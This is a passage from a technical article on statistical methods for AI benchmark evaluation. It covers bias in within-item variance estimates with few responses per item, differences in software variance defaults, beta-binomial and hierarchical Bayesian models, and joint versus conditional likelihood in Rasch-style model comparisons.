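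These formulas need at least two responses to every item. Leaving out items with only one response is safe if those items were selected at random. If the evaluator collected one response to each of the easiest items and several to each of the hardest, the response noise in the remaining items would not represent that of the whole benchmark.

To apply the jackknife when units have different numbers of observations, Dhaene and Jochmans put units with the same number in one group, correct each group's log-likelihood, and weight the groups by their total number of observations. For normal scores with different variances, this would estimate a third average, in which an item with four responses counts twice as much as one with two. Their method also requires that the reasons for the unequal numbers of observations be unrelated to the outcomes.

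Retrying only after failures violates that condition. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each item correctly, and the evaluator asks a second time only when the first answer is wrong. W is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Every item with two responses has a wrong first answer, and 80 percent of these items have a right second answer. One wrong and one right answer give an item variance of 0.5, so the average over these items is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which is 2.5 times W. Pooling and equal weighting both give this estimate because every retried item has exactly two responses.

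The direction of the error depends on how good the model is. With a 20 percent chance of success on every item, the same procedure would give 0.10 instead of 0.16. Retries also raise the benchmark score. At a true success rate of 80 percent, averaging each item's responses and then averaging over items would give 88 percent.

An evaluator who knows the retry rule can correct the bias in this case. The first responses alone give an unbiased benchmark score. The share of all items on which a wrong answer is followed by a right one estimates W, because that sequence has probability p(1 − p), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The correction works only if the evaluator followed the rule on every item and kept the responses in order.

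Retries after a network error cause no such problem if the errors are unrelated to the answers. Timeouts are riskier, since a model may take longest on the attempts it gets wrong.

### Wang's formulas and test

Wang gives the corrections as short array formulas. Let A be a table with N rows and K columns, and let var be a variance function that divides by the number of values. First compute the average variance within rows and divide it by K − 1:

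b = mean(var(A, axis=1)) / (K − 1)

Here axis=1 means that the function works along each row. The variance components are then

W: mean(var(A, axis=1)) + b

B: var(mean(A, axis=1)) − b

In the example, the average row variance is 3, so b is 1 and W is 4. The formula for B gives 3.5 instead of 5, because var divides the sum of the item averages' squared deviations by N instead of N − 1, which makes their variance 4.5 instead of 6. The difference matters with four items but hardly at all with hundreds. Wang tested corrections for small N and found that they always increased the errors, so he doesn't recommend them.

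He treats small K differently, because a bias in each item's estimate remains "no matter how big N is".

For two models that answered the same items, b is the sum of the two models' corrections, so the models can have different numbers of responses. The evaluator subtracts b from the variance of the differences between the models' averages on each item to get the between-item variance, and adds b to the sum of the two within-item variances.

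The 70 percent error in Wang's MATH500 test was in this between-item variance. With five responses per problem, the algebra predicts an error of that size when the variance of the models' combined response noise is about 3.5 times the between-item variance. Wang reports that the standard error from response noise on MATH500 is about twice the standard error from differences between problems, so the ratio of the variances is about 4, close to the required 3.5.

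Wang compared the uncorrected estimate with two corrections, which divide by K − 1 and by K in the formula for b. He concluded that the small-K correction was needed to reduce the error to an acceptable level. Dividing by K − 1 removes the bias completely, while dividing by K removes only most of it. At K = 5, a fifth would remain, so a bias of 70 percent would fall to 14 percent.

Wang also checked the estimators on simulated data with known variance components. He used several distributions of item difficulty, including uniform and beta, and also resampled real results. The typical relative error was below 25 percent at N = 100 and below 13 percent at N = 400. The between-item variance of the difference between two models was the hardest component to estimate because it tends to be the smallest.

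### What the software divides by

Wang's formulas depend on the default divisor in the variance function. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, divides by the number of values unless the user sets the ddof option to 1. Its documentation gives an example with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The default variance within each row is 0.25, whereas dividing by K − 1 gives 0.5.

pandas, a Python library for data tables, has the opposite default. An evaluator who groups responses by item and asks for the variance of each group gets the K − 1 version. The documentation for its pandas standard deviation function tells users to set ddof to 0 if they want to match NumPy.

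The two libraries therefore give different answers for the same benchmark. In the four-question example, averaging the item variances gives 3 with NumPy's default and 4 with pandas' default. Combining the pandas default with Wang's formula corrects for small K twice, giving b = 4/3 and W = 5.33, which is a third too high. At K = 2, the double correction would make W twice its correct value.

Setting ddof to 1 reduces the bias in a standard deviation but doesn't remove it. According to NumPy's documentation, the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is still biased. This matters if an evaluator averages the standard deviations of many items. For normal scores with equal variances, the average would be 20 percent too low at K = 2 and 6 percent too low at K = 5, even with the K − 1 divisor and unlimited items. The evaluator should average the variances first and then take the square root.

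Evaluation libraries often report a variance other than W. Inspect, a library from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a built-in var function that UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes as the sample variance over all scores. With many items, this is roughly B + W if the scores are single responses and B + W/K if they are item averages. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* lists accuracy and a standard error as the default metrics for Inspect's text-matching scorer.

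lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the documentation for another evaluation library, describes functions that reduce repeated evaluations. Once a library has reduced an item's responses to a single average, an evaluator can't recover W for graded scores from that average, so the individual scores need to be saved.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that can store each response in its own row. When items have repeated responses, the library calculates a confidence interval by resampling whole items together with all their responses. This accounts for B + W/K, so the interval is appropriate for generalizing to new items and needs no correction for small K when there are many items. The interval would be too wide for a fixed benchmark, and the paper doesn't describe a separate estimate of W.

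A quick test is to give the within-item variance function one item with the scores 0 and 1. The unbiased estimate is 0.5. If the function returns 0.25, it is dividing by K instead of K − 1, and multiplying its result by K/(K − 1) removes the bias.

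## Does treating items as draws from a distribution solve the problem?

Dividing by K − 1 removes the bias in W without assuming anything about the item means. An evaluator can instead assume the means are independent draws from one distribution and estimate that distribution rather than the individual means. This usually removes the bias too, but the result can depend on the shape chosen for the distribution and, in a Bayesian analysis, on the prior.

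### From N item means to one distribution

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a small example. Three times out of four, an evaluator draws a task that an agent solves 20 percent of the time, and otherwise a task that it solves 80 percent of the time. The probability that the agent solves a randomly drawn task twice in a row is the weighted average of the two cases:

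0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19

Statisticians say this averaging *integrates out* the item mean. The resulting *marginal likelihood* contains no item means. In this example it depends on only three unknowns, the two success probabilities and the share of easy tasks, so adding tasks to the benchmark adds data but no new unknowns. Those three numbers also determine the variance components, W = 0.16 and B = 0.0675.

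Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that if the incidental parameters are independent draws from a common unknown distribution, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a structural parameter converges to the true value under the usual regularity conditions. The distribution doesn't have to belong to a known family, because the method estimates it too. They applied the result to several problems, including fitting a straight line when both coordinates contain errors, which Wald had described to Neyman.

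One of the conditions is that different parameter values must imply different patterns of data. Normally distributed scores with one response per item don't meet this condition. Right-or-wrong scores meet it only in part, because K responses per item determine only the first K moments of the distribution of success probabilities. Two responses per item are still enough to determine W.

### The beta-binomial model

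For right-or-wrong items, the usual choice is a *beta distribution*, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, a and b. It is uniform when both equal 1. When both are below 1 it is U-shaped, with most items near 0 or 1. Averaging the binomial probability of x right answers over this distribution gives the *beta-binomial* model:

P(x right out of K) = C(K, x) × Beta(a + x, b + K − x) / Beta(a, b)

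Here C(K, x) is the number of orders in which x right answers can occur, and Beta( , ) is a standard function available in any statistics library. With two responses per item, the formula becomes:

P(2 right) = a(a + 1) / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

P(1 right) = 2ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

P(0 right) = b(b + 1) / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

The evaluator adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all items and finds the a and b that make the sum largest. The variance components follow:

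W = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

B = W / (a + b)

The intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). In Miller's uniform example, a = b = 1 gives W = 1/6, B = 1/12 and a correlation of 1/3, as before.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items twice each and gets both answers right on 600, one right on 200 and none right on 200. The best-fitting beta distribution has a = 0.64 and b = 0.27, which gives a within-item variance W of 0.10 and a between-item variance B of 0.11. The plug-in estimates are 0.05 and 0.16.

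This W is half the share of items on which the two responses disagree, so it equals the estimate from dividing by K − 1. The two estimates agree at K = 2 even if the true distribution is not a beta, because a beta distribution can match any mean and variance that varied success probabilities can have. With more responses per item, the shape of the true distribution starts to matter.

### Normal scores

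For graded scores, the *normal random-effects model* assumes that item means follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance B, and that responses vary around them with variance W. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from the item averages over all items, and let T = B + W/K be the variance of an item average. After integrating out the item means, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

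−(N(K − 1)/2) ln W − S/(2W) − (N/2) ln T − Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − μ)²/(2T)

The first two terms are the likelihood of the differences between responses to the same item, with the correct N(K − 1) degrees of freedom. The last two describe the item averages. The maximum is at W = S/(N(K − 1)), the same corrected estimate as before, unless the estimate of B would be negative.

In the earlier example of four questions with four marks each, maximum likelihood and restricted maximum likelihood both give W = 4. Maximum likelihood gives B = 3.5 because it divides the sum of squared deviations of the item averages by N, while restricted maximum likelihood divides by N − 1 and gives B = 5. The formula for W is unbiased even if the item means are far from normal.

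If the item averages are closer together than noise alone would make them, the estimate of B is zero, and all the scores are treated as draws around one mean. For the second model in that example, whose item averages were 6, 5, 5 and 4, this lowers the maximum-likelihood estimate of W from 4 to 3.5.

The fitted distribution also pulls each item's estimate towards the benchmark average. With B = 5 and W/K = 1, an item keeps 5/6 of its distance from the average, so an item with an average mark of 8 on a benchmark averaging 5 gets an estimate of 7.5. This *shrinkage* reduces the typical error for an item. But the variance of the shrunken estimates is about 4.2, which is less than B, so an evaluator should take B from the fitted model rather than compute it from these estimates.

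### Bayesian estimates depend on the prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator assumes about the unknowns before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a *posterior* distribution over the unknowns. In a *hierarchical* Bayesian model, the item means share a distribution whose parameters have their own priors. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter distinguishes *empirical Bayes*, which picks the shared parameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, from full Bayes, which reports the whole posterior, including the uncertainty in those parameters.

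An analysis can also be Bayesian without letting the items inform one another. In that case the Neyman–Scott problem can return.

Take normal scores with a common variance σ², and give every item mean a flat prior. The likelihood contains σ to the power −NK. Integrating out one item mean multiplies it by a constant times σ, because the plausible range for that mean is proportional to σ. Over N items, this gives

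σ^(−NK) × σ^N × exp(−S/(2σ²)) = σ^(−N(K − 1)) × exp(−S/(2σ²))

The exponent now contains the correct degrees of freedom. If the prior on the variance is 1/σ², the posterior concentrates on the true variance as the number of items grows.

The *Jeffreys prior* is a common default that doesn't depend on how the analyst parameterises the model. It is calculated from the information the data carry about all the parameters jointly. In this model each item mean contributes a factor of 1/σ, and *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) gives the resulting prior as 1/σ^(N + 2). The N extra factors cancel the σ^N from integrating over the item means, so the posterior concentrates on (K − 1)/K times the true variance, the same limit as maximum likelihood. *Objective Priors* (2011) gives this limit for estimates based on the Jeffreys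 prior and notes that the 1/σ² prior avoids it.

In the essay example, the true variance is 100 and K is 2. If the deviations have their expected size, the 95% posterior intervals are:

| Items (N) | Flat means, prior 1/σ² | Joint Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 to 135 | 41 to 61 |
| 10,000 | 97 to 103 | 49 to 51 |

The bias also depends on how the analyst summarises the posterior. Even with the 1/σ² prior, the single most probable combination of item means and variance puts σ² at S/(NK + 2), which is again about half the true value at K = 2. The analyst can avoid this bias by averaging over the item means before summarising σ². *RKL* (2017) proposes a different joint estimate of all the parameters that remains consistent under very general priors, including some in which the item means are not independent.

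Right-or-wrong items can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a model fails an item five times out of five, and the evaluator gives that item its own uniform prior. The posterior for its success probability is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 6, and the expected response variance is

(1 × 6) / (7 × 8) = 6/56 = 0.107

If success probabilities are uniformly distributed across the benchmark, 0.107 is correct on average for such items. But for an item that the model practically never solves, the correct value is close to zero. Averaging the estimates over a thousand of these items would still give 0.107, because the method applies the prior to each item separately.

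With K = 5 and many items, the average of these posterior variances converges to (20W + 6)/56. This equals W only when W is 1/6, its value when item difficulty is uniformly distributed. When W is 0.051, the median in Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the average converges to 0.125, almost two and a half times the true value. The plug-in estimate would be much closer, at 0.041.

The uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every item. *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) describes a similar case, a table of counts with 998 empty cells. The Jeffreys prior adds the equivalent of half an observation to each empty cell, or 499 in total, and these outweigh the cells that contain data. The paper reports no multivariable example in which it would recommend the Jeffreys prior.

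A hierarchical model avoids this by learning the distribution from all the items. If the fitted beta distribution has a = b = 0.1, most items are close to certain success or certain failure. An item with five failures then has an expected response variance of 0.016 instead of 0.107.

### When the distribution has the wrong shape

Suppose an evaluator fits a beta-binomial model to five responses per item, but success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution. With unlimited items, the estimates of W converge to these values:

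| Success probabilities | True W | Plug-in | Beta-binomial | Dividing by K − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 40% of items at 0, 40% at 1, 20% at 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Half of items at 0.05, half at 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

The beta-binomial estimate is 8 percent too low in the second row and 12 percent too high in the third. A U-shaped beta distribution resembles both benchmarks, but it can't reproduce the exact shares of items with each number of right answers. These errors are smaller than the plug-in bias of 20 percent, and like that bias they don't shrink as items are added. An evaluator who needs only W has little reason to accept these errors, since dividing by K − 1 works for a distribution of any shape. A fitted distribution is more useful for questions about single items or about how difficulty varies.

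A more flexible distribution also reduces the error. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counted how many language models in a group judged each case correctly. The counts peaked at both ends, where nearly all the models were right or nearly all were wrong. A binomial model with one shared accuracy has only one peak. It also predicts that majority voting keeps improving as more models are added, but the actual error rate stayed about level. The paper instead proposes a mixture of several beta-binomials.

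A beta-binomial model's intervals can miss the true value even when the model clearly improves on a binomial one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated the error rates of language models that judged answers repeatedly, and compared the estimates with human labels in 42 settings. The binomial model's interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value from human labels. The beta-binomial interval contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one dataset, VerifyBench, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder version. In seven of the 11 misses, the judge did not accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, so the beta-binomial model could not reliably use the verdicts to distinguish the two groups.

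### Runs that agree more often than the model expects

Agents often pass or fail a task on every attempt. In *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, on the 165 tasks of GAIA. They usually ran ten attempts per task, for 11,650 attempts in all. Most success rates were 0 or 1, with few in between.

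Luettgau and colleagues fitted two hierarchical Bayesian models with effects for the AI model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort. The binomial version assumes that these effects add up to the exact success probability on a log-odds scale. The beta-binomial version uses the sum only as an average and draws a separate success probability around it for each combination of these factors. The beta-binomial version did better on a standard measure of how well a statistical model would predict new data, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. With it, they found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

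The priors are worth checking when there is much less data than this. In the beta-binomial version, the spread of success probabilities depends on a concentration parameter, a + b. Its prior has a mean of 10 and puts only an 18 percent probability on values below 2, where a distribution centred on one half becomes U-shaped. Data from thousands of attempts can outweigh this prior, but data from a pilot with a few tasks might not. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the priors before fitting the model and checking that the results look plausible.

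*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. When the amount of agent data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Some of that stability comes from the prior, which is designed to pull estimates from small samples towards the same values, so stability alone doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

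*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, studied the same extra agreement between runs on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Its hierarchical model predicts success from an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty. Adding a single concentration parameter, κ, for variation around that prediction markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when comparing two agents.

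The size of the effect depends on κ and K. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.5, κ is 1 and the agent makes four attempts. The variance of the average of the four scores is 0.25/4, or 0.063, under the binomial model and 0.156 under the beta-binomial model, which is 2.5 times as large.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in security testing. They asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four passes per vulnerability, with and without extra background about the code. The beta-binomial version of the ability-and-difficulty model predicted the results far better than the binomial version. Letting vulnerabilities also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones did not improve the predictions further. The researchers did not try to estimate several skills per model, because four passes are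 too few.

Extra agreement between runs has two possible explanations. A model may be better or worse at a particular item than its general ability and the item's difficulty predict. That is a real difference between item means, and the estimate of W, which is based on differences between responses, is still correct. Alternatively, the runs may not be independent, for instance because a provider's server returned cached results. The runs then share some noise that doesn't appear in the differences between them, so the estimate of W is too low even after dividing by K − 1. The beta-binomial model fits both cases equally well, and an evaluator would have to repeat the runs under fresh conditions to tell them apart.

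### Related items and benchmarks that nobody sampled

Kiefer and Wolfowitz's result requires independent draws, but benchmark items are often related. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that model performance is correlated across prompts beyond chance, partly because some prompts have similar meanings and partly because language models share weaknesses. Accounting for these correlations changed the model rankings on major benchmarks.

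Related items do little harm to the estimate of W, which comes from comparisons within each item, but they matter for the new-items target. Suppose the 100 items in Miller's uniform example form 20 groups of five, and all the items in a group are equally hard. With K = 5, the standard error for new groups of items is 6.7 percentage points, but assuming the 100 items are independent would give 3.4.

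A hierarchical model can include the groups as another level if the evaluator knows them. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead infer the groups from the prompts. They convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and look for clusters. On benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the mean absolute error of their performance estimates by 4 to 73 percent.

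The problem is harder when a benchmark's items were not drawn at random, because no statistical model can determine which population they represent. AISLE, the security company that built HoF-Bench, discovered all of the vulnerabilities in it. Simecek and colleagues chose software projects in which the company had found at least five vulnerabilities. Given background, the median model found 81 percent of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript code at least once in four passes, 63 percent in PHP and 31 percent in C. A model with exactly those rates would score 53 percent on the benchmark, almost half of which is C code, but 59 percent on an equal mix of the three languages.

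The fitted distribution of difficulty describes the mix of items that the benchmark's builders chose. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about their own framework, which treats independent draws as a modelling assumption, and add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. But the mix is part of the definition of the fixed-benchmark target, so an evaluator can use a random-effects model to estimate W for these N items without believing that anyone sampled them.

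A hierarchical model of the population also does not automatically correct the standard errors reported for single items. Milletarì and Kundu calculate each task's variance from its observed success rate, so a task with no successes still gets a standard error of zero.

### Prompts and judges as further sources of variance

The same kind of model can separate several sources of variation. Messing treats both items and prompt wordings as random draws and uses restricted maximum likelihood to estimate the variance from each source and from their combinations. Messing treats judges and temperatures as fixed because evaluators usually choose them on purpose.

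One application used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged 141 responses from four other models, with five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repetitions. Differences between judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular items added 17 percent, and differences in how they reacted to the prompt wording added 12 percent. Variation between repetitions of the same judgment added less than 0.5 percent, so even a perfect correction to the estimate of repetition noise would hardly change the overall standard error.

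The pattern was different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance, and all the terms involving prompt wording together made up 2.7 percent. Each answer is scored right or wrong, so a normal model can't be exactly correct, but when the model was refitted on a log-odds scale, questions still had the largest share and prompt terms made up 6.1 percent.

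Treating prompt wordings as random draws raises the same difficulty as treating items that way, because the result depends on which wordings count as part of the population. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter answer, which caused many responses to be cut off. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the prompt terms to 70 percent.

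An interval that ignores the choice of judge and prompt misses the true value more often as items are added, because the interval narrows while the error from that choice doesn't shrink. The Neyman–Scott bias doesn't have this effect. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model responses, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Intervals that included the variance from judges and prompts had coverage of 95% or above.

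## What goes wrong in item response models, logistic comparisons and pass@k?

So far, having few responses per item has distorted estimates of noise but not the difference between two models' average scores. That difference is linear in the scores, so errors in the item averages cancel over many items. They don't cancel when an evaluator compares models on a nonlinear scale, such as log-odds, or reports a nonlinear function of each item's success rate, such as the chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5). The comparison can then be biased, however many items there are.

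### Two models that answer every item once

Suppose models A and B each answer 500 items once, with these made-up results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 200 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 200 |

A scores 52 percent and B scores 48 percent. The 4-point difference is an unbiased estimate, and its standard error for new items is 2.0 points.

A gap in percentage points is hard to apply to easier or harder items, because a model can't gain 4 points on items it already solves 98 percent of the time. Many analysts therefore use *logistic regression*, which models the *odds* of a right answer, p/(1 − p). Give each item an intercept αᵢ for its difficulty, and give A a constant advantage δ:

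ln(odds that B solves item i) = αᵢ

ln(odds that A solves item i) = αᵢ + δ

Here δ is a structural parameter. The intercepts are incidental, since each affects only two responses.

*Joint maximum likelihood* estimates δ and all the intercepts together. If both models solved an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's intercept increases, so the estimated intercept is infinite and the item has no influence on δ. If both models failed, the intercept goes to minus infinity and the item again has no influence. The estimate of δ therefore depends only on the 100 items that exactly one model solved.

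On each of these items, the best-fitting intercept makes the two fitted probabilities add up to 1, the number of right answers. If the fitted probability is q for A, it is 1 − q for B. The likelihood that A is right and B is wrong is then q × q, and the likelihood of the reverse is (1 − q)². Over 60 items of one type and 40 of the other, this gives

q¹²⁰ × (1 − q)⁸⁰

which is highest at q = 0.6. A's fitted odds are 0.6/0.4 and B's are 0.4/0.6, so the estimated odds ratio is 2.25.

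The correct estimate of the odds ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, but the joint estimate is 2.25. On the log scale, the joint estimate is 0.81, twice the correct 0.41. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2022), in *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling*, credit Andersen with proving in 1973 that the joint estimate of the log odds ratio converges to exactly twice the true value in this situation. If B solves an item half the time, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that A solves it 60 percent of the time, whereas 2.25 would mean 69 percent.

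The joint fit also overstates the precision of the comparison. q¹²⁰ × (1 − q)⁸⁰ is the likelihood of 200 independent observations, but only 100 items are informative. The estimated log-odds difference is therefore 2.8 times its reported standard error, instead of the correct 2.0. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference 17 percent of the time, the same rate as the plug-in test with two responses per item.

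Without item intercepts, the odds ratio calculated from 52 and 48 percent is only 1.17. This correctly compares the odds of success on a randomly chosen item, but it understates A's advantage on any given item, because most of the 500 items are so easy or so hard that both models get the same result. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, found errors in both directions when he simulated a similar model, the probit, with three observations per group. Both coefficients had a true value of 1, but their estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.66 without group intercepts, and 1.87 and 1.77 with them.

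### Conditioning on the item's total

The item intercept cancels if we consider only which model was right, given that exactly one was. The two possible outcomes have these probabilities:

P(only A right) = exp(αᵢ + δ) / D

P(only B right) = exp(αᵢ) / D

where D is the same in both, (1 + exp(αᵢ + δ))(1 + exp(αᵢ)). Dividing one by the other leaves exp(δ), whatever the item's difficulty.

If the odds ratio is 1.5, A's odds of solving each item are 1.5 times B's. On an item that B solves half the time, A succeeds 60 percent of the time, so A alone succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B alone with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. On a hard item that B solves 10 percent of the time, A succeeds about 14 percent of the time, and the two probabilities are 0.129 and 0.086. Their ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so an evaluator can pool easy and hard items without knowing which are which. If A alone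 solves 60 items and B alone solves 40, the estimated odds ratio is 60/40.

This is *conditional maximum likelihood* for right-or-wrong data. It also works with several responses per model. If each model answers an item twice and two of the four answers are right, A may have given none, one or both of the right answers. For an odds ratio of φ, the probabilities of these cases are in the ratio 1 : 4φ : φ², which again doesn't depend on αᵢ. In general, the analyst uses the probability of each item's pattern of right and wrong answers, given the number that are right. The probabilities of all patterns with the same number of right answers share the same factor involving αᵢ, so it cancels.

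Items that every model solved or every model failed don't contribute to the estimate, because only one response pattern is possible for them. The method also doesn't estimate how hard the items are, so the analyst can't use it alone to predict a benchmark score.

### The Rasch model, with items in the place of people

*Item response theory* applies this kind of model to whole tests. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each model an ability θⱼ and each item a difficulty bᵢ:

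P(model j solves item i) = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

With two models, this is the logistic regression above, with αᵢ = θ_B − bᵢ and δ = θ_A − θ_B.

Psychologists developed these methods for tests in which many people answer a few dozen questions. In AI evaluations, a few models often answer many questions. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), lists 48 models and 12,257 questions for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 14 agents and 812 tasks for the web-navigation benchmark WebArena. Items therefore have the statistical role that people have in a school test, because there are many of them and each has few responses.

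Which parameters are incidental depends on which side of the table grows:

| What grows | Incidental parameters | Effect on joint maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Items, with the same models | Item difficulties | Differences in ability stay too large |
| Models, with the same items | Model abilities | Differences in difficulty stay too large |
| Both | None with a fixed number of observations | The bias can disappear |

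If the numbers of items and models both grow, each ability is estimated from more items and each difficulty from more models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, note that the joint and marginal likelihoods then converge in a certain sense, so the estimates from either can approximate those from the other. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh find this argument unconvincing when the smaller of the two numbers is not large, which is a fair objection when comparing two or five models.

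For the case where only items grow, Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh report a simple rule. If each item has n responses in total, the joint estimate of an ability difference is too large by a factor of about n/(n − 1). All the models' responses to the item count towards n. Repeated responses count too, as long as the models are fairly close in ability. For two models with a true odds ratio of 1.5, the joint estimate converges to about these values:

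| Responses per item from each model (K) | Total responses per item (n) | Factor on the log-odds difference | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.05 | 1.53 |

Ten models with one response each have the same n as two models with five responses each, so the error is again about 11 percent. With one response per item, the error would be about 8 percent for the 14 WebArena agents and 2 percent for the 48 models on MMLU-Pro. It doesn't change the order of the models if they all answer the same items, because their Rasch abilities then rank them in the same order as their average scores.

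The rule can understate the bias when effects are large. Greene simulated 1,000 groups, each with its own intercept, and two predictors whose true coefficients were 1. With two observations per group, the logistic estimate of the first coefficient averaged 2.02. It fell to 1.38 with five observations and 1.07 with 20, while the rule gives 1.25 and 1.05. Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. An evaluator would have the same problem if they gave each item an intercept and estimated the effect of something that varies between responses, such as reasoning effort.

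The direction of the bias depends on the model. In Greene's simulations with two observations per group, joint estimation barely biased the coefficients of a model for scores cut off at zero, but it made the estimated noise standard deviation 36 percent too small. In a model for durations, one coefficient was 29 percent too low and the other 28 percent too high. So an evaluator who analyses how long agents take to finish tasks can't assume the logistic correction applies.

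### Joint, conditional or marginal?

Joint maximum likelihood is the simplest method to program, but conditional maximum likelihood is safer for comparing a few models on many items because it estimates differences in ability consistently for any distribution of item difficulty.

*Marginal maximum likelihood* treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution and averages over them, as the beta-binomial model does with success probabilities. It uses more of the data and estimates how difficulty varies, but it requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Assuming the wrong shape usually harms the estimated spread of difficulty more than it harms comparisons between models.

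The usual marginal method also assumes that an item's difficulty is unrelated to which models answered it, which matters more when the table has gaps. Truong and Koyejo describe a table for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 72 models and 1,055 problems. It is only 88.8 percent full because evaluators ran older models on earlier, smaller sets. If the later problems are harder, a marginal fit that ignores their date could attribute some of that difficulty to lower ability in the newer models. Conditional likelihood avoids this error because it compares only models that answered the same problem.

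Item response software written for school tests usually averages over the people and estimates a separate difficulty for each question. If an evaluator enters 14 agents as the people and 812 benchmark items as the questions, the program averages over the agents but still estimates 812 difficulties from 14 results each. With many items, this behaves much like joint estimation. Swapping the rows and columns, so that the program averages over the items, avoids the problem.

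More responses from the same models reduce the bias in comparing those models, as the table of odds ratios shows. But *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking one model repeatedly doesn't create new independent respondents. An evaluator who wants to know how an item behaves across models in general needs more models. The paper also uses the answer-option probabilities that some systems report, which carry more information than a single right-or-wrong result, and combines them with ordinary scores from systems that don't report probabilities.

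### When items have their own slopes

The Rasch model assumes that a given advantage in ability has the same effect on the log-odds for every item. The *two-parameter model* drops this assumption by giving each item a slope aᵢ as well as an intercept dᵢ:

ln(odds that model j solves item i) = dᵢ + aᵢθⱼ

An item's slope measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The slope can be near zero if, for example, the item's answer key is wrong.

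Conditioning on the item's total still removes dᵢ, but not aᵢ. Given that exactly one of models A and B was right, the odds that it was A are exp(aᵢ(θ_A − θ_B)). If the ability difference is 0.41, these odds are about 1.5 for an item with slope 1 and 2.25 for an item with slope 2, so pooling the two items mixes different odds.

To remove the slope as well, the analyst would have to condition on the sum of the abilities of the models that solved the item. Those abilities are unknown, so the analyst can't calculate the sum from the scores and has to assume a distribution for the slopes or collect results from many models. Conditioning also fails for probit models, which replace the logistic curve with a normal one. In Greene's simulations with five observations per group, the joint probit estimates averaged 1.59 for a true value of 1, which was even worse than the logistic estimates.

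### The spread of fitted abilities

To estimate how much models differ in ability overall, the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter on reliability, from the same textbook, corrects the variance of the fitted abilities for estimation error by subtracting their average squared standard error. For each model, the squared standard error is

1 / Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

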